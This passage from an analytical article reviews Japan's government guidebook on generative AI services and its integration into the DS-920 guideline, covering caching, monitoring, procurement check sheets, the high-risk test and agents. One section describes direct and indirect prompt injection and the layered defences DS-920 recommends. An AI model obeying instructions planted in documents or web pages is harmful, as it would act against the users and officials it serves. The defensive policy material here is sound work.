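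Here *s* is the similarity, *t* is the similarity at which a match is as likely to be right as wrong, and γ sets how steeply the chance of a correct match rises with similarity. When that chance is too low, vCache calls the model, which a service limited to tested outputs cannot do. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) found that, with errors limited to 1%, vCache could reuse an answer for only 5% of search queries and a newer method for 12%. A service on one narrow subject would probably do better, because its users repeat themselves more. These caches also hold unchecked answers. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a store of verified answers that matched only exact repeats of a question. The store returned almost no outdated answers but covered just 13% of questions. The paper did not test the guidebook's combination of verified answers and similarity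 matching.

Developers still need to test rephrased questions, although the guidebook says that similarity matching greatly reduces this need, because the matching must now handle all the variety in users' questions that the model handled before. They should test it with rewordings that ought to match and near misses that ought not to. The service can also show the stored question above its answer, or list several and let the user choose, so that a mismatch is easy to see. When no stored question fits, the service should refer the user to a person. With these additions, the design is still the best choice for a public service on a limited subject.

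### Monitoring in operation

Once a service is running, the guidebook tells officials to measure it against the targets in their budget request. For batch processing, they track technical figures such as the share of requests that succeed. For search, they can test whether the AI changes how often people click on a result or leave immediately, using a randomised comparison as they would for a model update. The AI adds to the running cost, so officials should check that the improvement is worth the money.

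For tools that write queries or code, the two figures to track are the share of suitable outputs and the working time saved. Timing staff with and without the AI is more accurate than surveying them, but it takes so much work that most ministries will have to rely on surveys. If an official could not write code before, the time they would have needed to learn may count as a saving, but only for the first task.

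Miyoshi City's trial is a useful example of monitoring by sampling. The city divided the month into four periods and reviewed about 50 calls from each. It could not say whether the AI had reduced the staff's workload, because nobody had recorded how long calls took before the trial. Ministries that want to show a reduced workload need to collect such figures before launch.

Officials also have to watch for changes in the model and in what people use the service for. If the service no longer meets its requirements, they should consider repairing, suspending or closing it.

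What people type into a chatbot is the best evidence of what they want from it, and the guidebook recommends turning real questions into new test cases. But because talking to a chatbot can feel like writing to a person, users may feel that officials who read the logs are invading their privacy, even if the terms of use allow it. The guidebook recommends strict rules on handling the logs and a design that takes account of users' feelings, but it doesn't describe such a design. A notice beside the text box would be a start, as would asking permission before a conversation becomes a test case. Miyoshi City published no telephone numbers or summaries of individual calls, which protects callers from outsiders but doesn't address objections to officials reading the logs.

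## How it was received and what replaced it

### Reception

Independent comment on the guidebook is scarce, and most of the visible attention came from elsewhere in the government. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set up in February 2024, listed the guidebook in two yearly factsheets. The first describes the guidebook's purpose in one paragraph, among guidelines on schools, medical data and farming contracts. *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) has much the same paragraph and adds that DS-920 has absorbed the guidebook. Neither factsheet assesses the guidebook's advice, so the listings show only that J-AISI thought it relevant to AI safety.

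The guidebook's narrow readership may partly explain the lack of response. Local governments have mostly needed rules for staff who use AI services, such as Chiba Prefecture's guideline (version 4.0, February 2026). The guidebook addresses the smaller group who design and run such services, and it was a standalone document for only a year.

The best evidence that anyone used the guidebook is that DS-920 cites it as a source for some requirements. The citation is not an independent assessment, because the Digital Agency provides the secretariat of the board that reviews DS-920.

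### From reference material to binding guideline

The executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society adopted DS-920 on 27 May 2025. Ten days later the Digital Agency announced on the guidebook's web page that it would integrate the content into DS-920 and update it there.

DS-920 is "normative", meaning that ministries must follow it when they build and manage information systems. The first edition applied in full to generative AI systems that ministries buy or use from April 2026, and as far as possible to systems bought or used the year before. It exempts systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information on national security and public order. It does not bind contractors directly, so officials have to write its requirements into specifications and contracts.

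Each ministry must appoint a chief AI officer (CAIO), normally its chief digital officer or a deputy. Under the 2026 edition, the CAIO writes the ministry's rules for staff, arranges training, keeps track of its generative AI systems and reports on them about once a quarter. This improves on the guidebook, which left open who was responsible once a service was running. But the CAIO must also promote the use of AI, and so has a reason to want projects to go ahead when deciding whether they are high-risk.

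The quarterly reports go to an advisory board of experts, who may come from inside or outside government. The board also assesses projects that are probably high-risk, collects incident reports and considers changes to DS-920. It can ask for a report on a project even if the CAIO has rated it low-risk. However, the board only gives advice, and DS-920 doesn't let it stop a project. The agreement on ChatGPT, which DS-920 replaced, was stricter on this point because ministries needed central approval before using sensitive information.

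### What the check sheets kept

DS-920 comes with a check sheet for procurement and another for contracts. The procurement sheet in the 2026 edition has 33 requirements for suppliers. Twenty apply to every purchase in principle, seven apply in particular circumstances, such as public use or personal data, and six can earn a bidder extra points. For each requirement, the sheet suggests measures a supplier could take and, in most cases, evidence it could show. It cites the guidebook for five of the 33:

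| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Work to meet the expected quality, with test cases for the planned use | Basic |
| Disclose the model and its version | Basic |
| Let officials check for hidden prompts and settings | Extra points |
| Store and export chat histories and saved prompts | Extra points |
| Reduce the risks of major model updates and migration | Basic |

The guidebook's three checks for vendor lock-in remain almost word for word, but meeting two of them only earns a supplier extra points, so one that hides part of the prompt and offers no export can still win the contract. The 2026 revision partly compensates by adding a basic requirement that suppliers design systems so that a ministry can switch models or vendors. One suggested measure is a layer of software between the system and the model, so that developers can replace the model without rebuilding everything else.

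The advice on updates has become stronger. After a major update or large-scale additional training, the officials who run a service must check its quality, bias, security and cost before they release the new version to users. They may take into account the system's purpose and the cost of checking.

The contract check sheet's advice on guaranteed quality does not fit easily with the guidebook's 99% standard for a chatbot. The sheet warns that suppliers may be unable to guarantee a level of accuracy that depends on the underlying model, and in that case it recommends a contract for technical help with improving quality. This is realistic, because a supplier that rents a model does not control it, but it leaves the ministry with the risk of a poor result. Officials therefore have another reason to test competing products before they sign.

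DS-920 omits much of the guidebook's design advice, including the tested-output-only design, the procedure for sorting public comments, and the method for estimating token costs. Of the guidebook's six unsuitable uses, it keeps mainly work that requires a professional qualification, which it treats as a sign of high risk. The check sheet's measures against false output include asking a second model the same factual questions and comparing the answers, although two models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. The measures do not include the guidebook's better remedy for questions about figures, which is to query a database.

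DS-920 therefore integrated only part of the guidebook. It includes the advice that officials could turn into requirements for suppliers, but omits most of the advice on how to design a service. The Digital Agency kept the guidebook available for download when it announced the integration, and designers still have good reason to read it.

### What DS-920 added

The 2026 edition fills several gaps in the guidebook's treatment of risk. The most important is prompt injection. DS-920 distinguishes direct attacks, in which the attacker types the instructions, from indirect ones, in which the model finds them in a document or web page. It accepts that no single defence is sure to work and tells officials to combine several. The suggested measures include:

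- checking prompts and outside data for suspicious instructions before the model processes them;
- marking outside data clearly, so that the model treats it with more caution than the user's prompt;
- checking the output before anyone receives it;
- giving the software that connects the model to other systems only the permissions it needs.

The last of these supplies the limit on database access that the guidebook left out.

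DS-920 also deals with leaks inside a ministry, which the guidebook overlooked. Designers of systems that search internal documents should match access to each user's role, so that officials cannot get answers drawn from files they are not allowed to open.

The procurement sheet makes limiting harmful bias and unjust discrimination a basic requirement only for services open to the general public. It does not require this safeguard by default for an internal tool that helps officials screen applications, though such a tool can do at least as much harm. Ministries must still monitor the tool for bias once it is running, and DS-920 suggests testing for bias before release.

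The DS-920 check sheet also suggests that if members of the public might enter personal information, the system should, in principle, use what they type only to answer them. This protects users, but it may prevent officials from following the guidebook's advice to turn real questions into test cases. Elsewhere, DS-920 recommends sampling logs to monitor quality, so officials need to settle the permitted uses in the terms of service.

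Ministries do not have to apply every requirement in full. DS-920 tells them to weigh risk against effort and warns that the complete list may be excessive for a small trial. It also suggests that an internal tool for searching large numbers of documents may not need the requirements on harmful or false output. This is reasonable if the tool only returns documents. If it also summarises them, it can hallucinate, so officials should keep the requirement on false output.

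### The seven missing frameworks

DS-920 deals unevenly with the seven frameworks that the guidebook lacked.

| Missing framework | What DS-920 provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a form of provision | Three types of purchase, defined by the contract and the amount of custom development | A way to compare value for money |
| Reducing costs | Advice to consider shared government systems | Concrete steps for each form of provision |
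| Risk management planning | A high-risk test, reports to the board and duties after an incident | A detailed method for analysing a project's risks |
| Testing non-functional requirements | Suggested tests for overload; references to the standard specification template | Target values, for example for response time |
| Quality assurance | Test cases, suggested scores and examples of evidence | Pass marks |
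| User feedback | User surveys and log checks | A set procedure for turning feedback into improvements |
| Quality management in operation | Duties for the CAIO and the officials who run the service | How often to check, and how many outputs |

The clearest progress is on responsibility and risk management. Cost has received the least attention. Officials may have more help with quality than the public can see. According to the board's papers of March 2026, the secretariat planned to name specific evaluation tools and benchmarks only in a version for government use, because it saw a risk in publishing them.

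### The June 2026 revision

The board discussed possible changes at its first meeting, in September 2025, and the second edition followed on 12 June 2026. Most of it took effect on 1 September.

The first edition covered only text-generating AI built on large language models. The second covers systems that take in text or speech and produce text, images or speech. It also gives examples of incidents that ministries should report, such as a synthetic voice that sounds like a well-known person or a speech recognition error that changes the meaning of an important record.

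DS-920 only partly covers AI agents, which act with some autonomy to reach a goal. Since 1 July 2026, ministries have had to include agents, as well as AI that takes in images or produces video, in their reports to the board and in their incident procedures. DS-920 sets no general technical measures for agents, on the grounds that the government's use of them does not yet justify any.

The one exception is for systems that let staff build their own agents. The ministry must either restrict agents that carry out tasks without anyone judging the output, or require staff to report them before use. This is a sensible minimum, because a CAIO cannot manage agents that nobody has reported. But reporting an agent does not make it safer, and DS-920 gives the CAIO little guidance on what to do next.

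### The high-risk test

The CAIO decides whether a planned use is probably high-risk. A positive answer does not forbid the project, but the ministry must report its plans for reducing risk and maintaining quality to the advisory board. The 2025 edition had four criteria: who uses the system, what the task is, whether the system handles sensitive or personal data, and whether officials judge the output. The 2026 edition has three, which work as a sequence:

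1. **The task.** If a fault in the output could have serious effects, the use is probably high-risk. Examples are tasks that affect people's rights, safety or property, or a company's business.
2. **The users.** If the general public can use the system, it is probably high-risk. If the users are officials, or particular outsiders able to judge the output, the CAIO goes on to the last question.
3. **The output.** If people use the output without judging whether it is appropriate, the use is probably high-risk. Otherwise it is probably not.

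The March 2026 papers explain why the criterion on data disappeared. The secretariat expected more and more projects to use sensitive or personal information. The old test rated such projects as high-risk even if the ministry had taken proper precautions against leaks. The secretariat therefore proposed to make access control and protection against AI-specific leaks compulsory, and to remove the data criterion from the test.

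The argument has merit, since a test that flags nearly every project gives the board little information, but it assumes that ministries will carry out the precautions. The main text of DS-920 requires access controls, but some AI-specific safeguards appear only among the check sheet's suggested measures, which suppliers need not adopt. A badly protected system holding a lot of personal data can now pass as low-risk, and the board may see it only as a line in a quarterly report.

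DS-920 applies the new test to two everyday cases. In the first, an AI search service summarises the public services that match a registered website user's needs and links to the right procedure. This is low-risk because a mistake would not have serious effects, the user counts as a specific outsider, and someone judges the output. In the second, an AI answers incoming emails automatically. A mistake would again not have serious effects, and only one ministry uses the system, but the use is high-risk because no official reads and judges the replies.

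The revision probably reversed both ratings. The old test treated all outside users as the public and rated their use as high-risk. It allowed unchecked output for minor tasks within one ministry, although the criterion on data might have applied to the emails, which usually contain personal information. The secretariat tightened the rule on unchecked output because the test would now also cover images and agents, and the secretariat could not yet say in general how much harm their unchecked output might do.

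The rating of the email system is more convincing than that of the search service, because registering on a website does not teach anyone to recognise a wrong summary. Without registration, the search service would be open to the general public and probably high-risk, although its answers would be no worse. The real safeguard is the link to the official procedure, which lets the user check the summary. DS-920 acknowledges the value of easy access to sources and tells CAIOs not to apply the criteria mechanically.

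The sequence also doesn't account for the guidebook's safest option. The test rates a public chatbot as probably high-risk at the second step, before the question about output, even if staff have checked every stored answer. A CAIO can depart from that result, and there would be a good case for doing so if the chatbot gave only checked answers on a harmless subject.

### Gennai

The largest test of these rules is Gennai, the government's shared AI platform, which is meant for about 180,000 staff. By late October 2026 it had agent functions and a safety standard dated 20 October. If staff can use those functions to build agents that act on unchecked output, the restriction or reporting rule in DS-920 applies.

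A shared platform can save money and spare each ministry from building its own safeguards, but a fault in it can affect many ministries at once. The 2025 edition rated use across ministries as riskier for this reason. The 2026 test rates it the same as use within one ministry, because staff everywhere now have rules and training. The older view was more cautious for a platform of this size, since training may help an official notice a bad answer but does not reduce the number of offices that receive one after a faulty update.

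A staff survey dated 30 October had 6,439 respondents, about 3.6% of the planned number of users. Such surveys can show whether staff find a tool useful, but they won't reveal mistakes that nobody noticed. Ministries need to compare samples of the output with reliable sources to find such mistakes.
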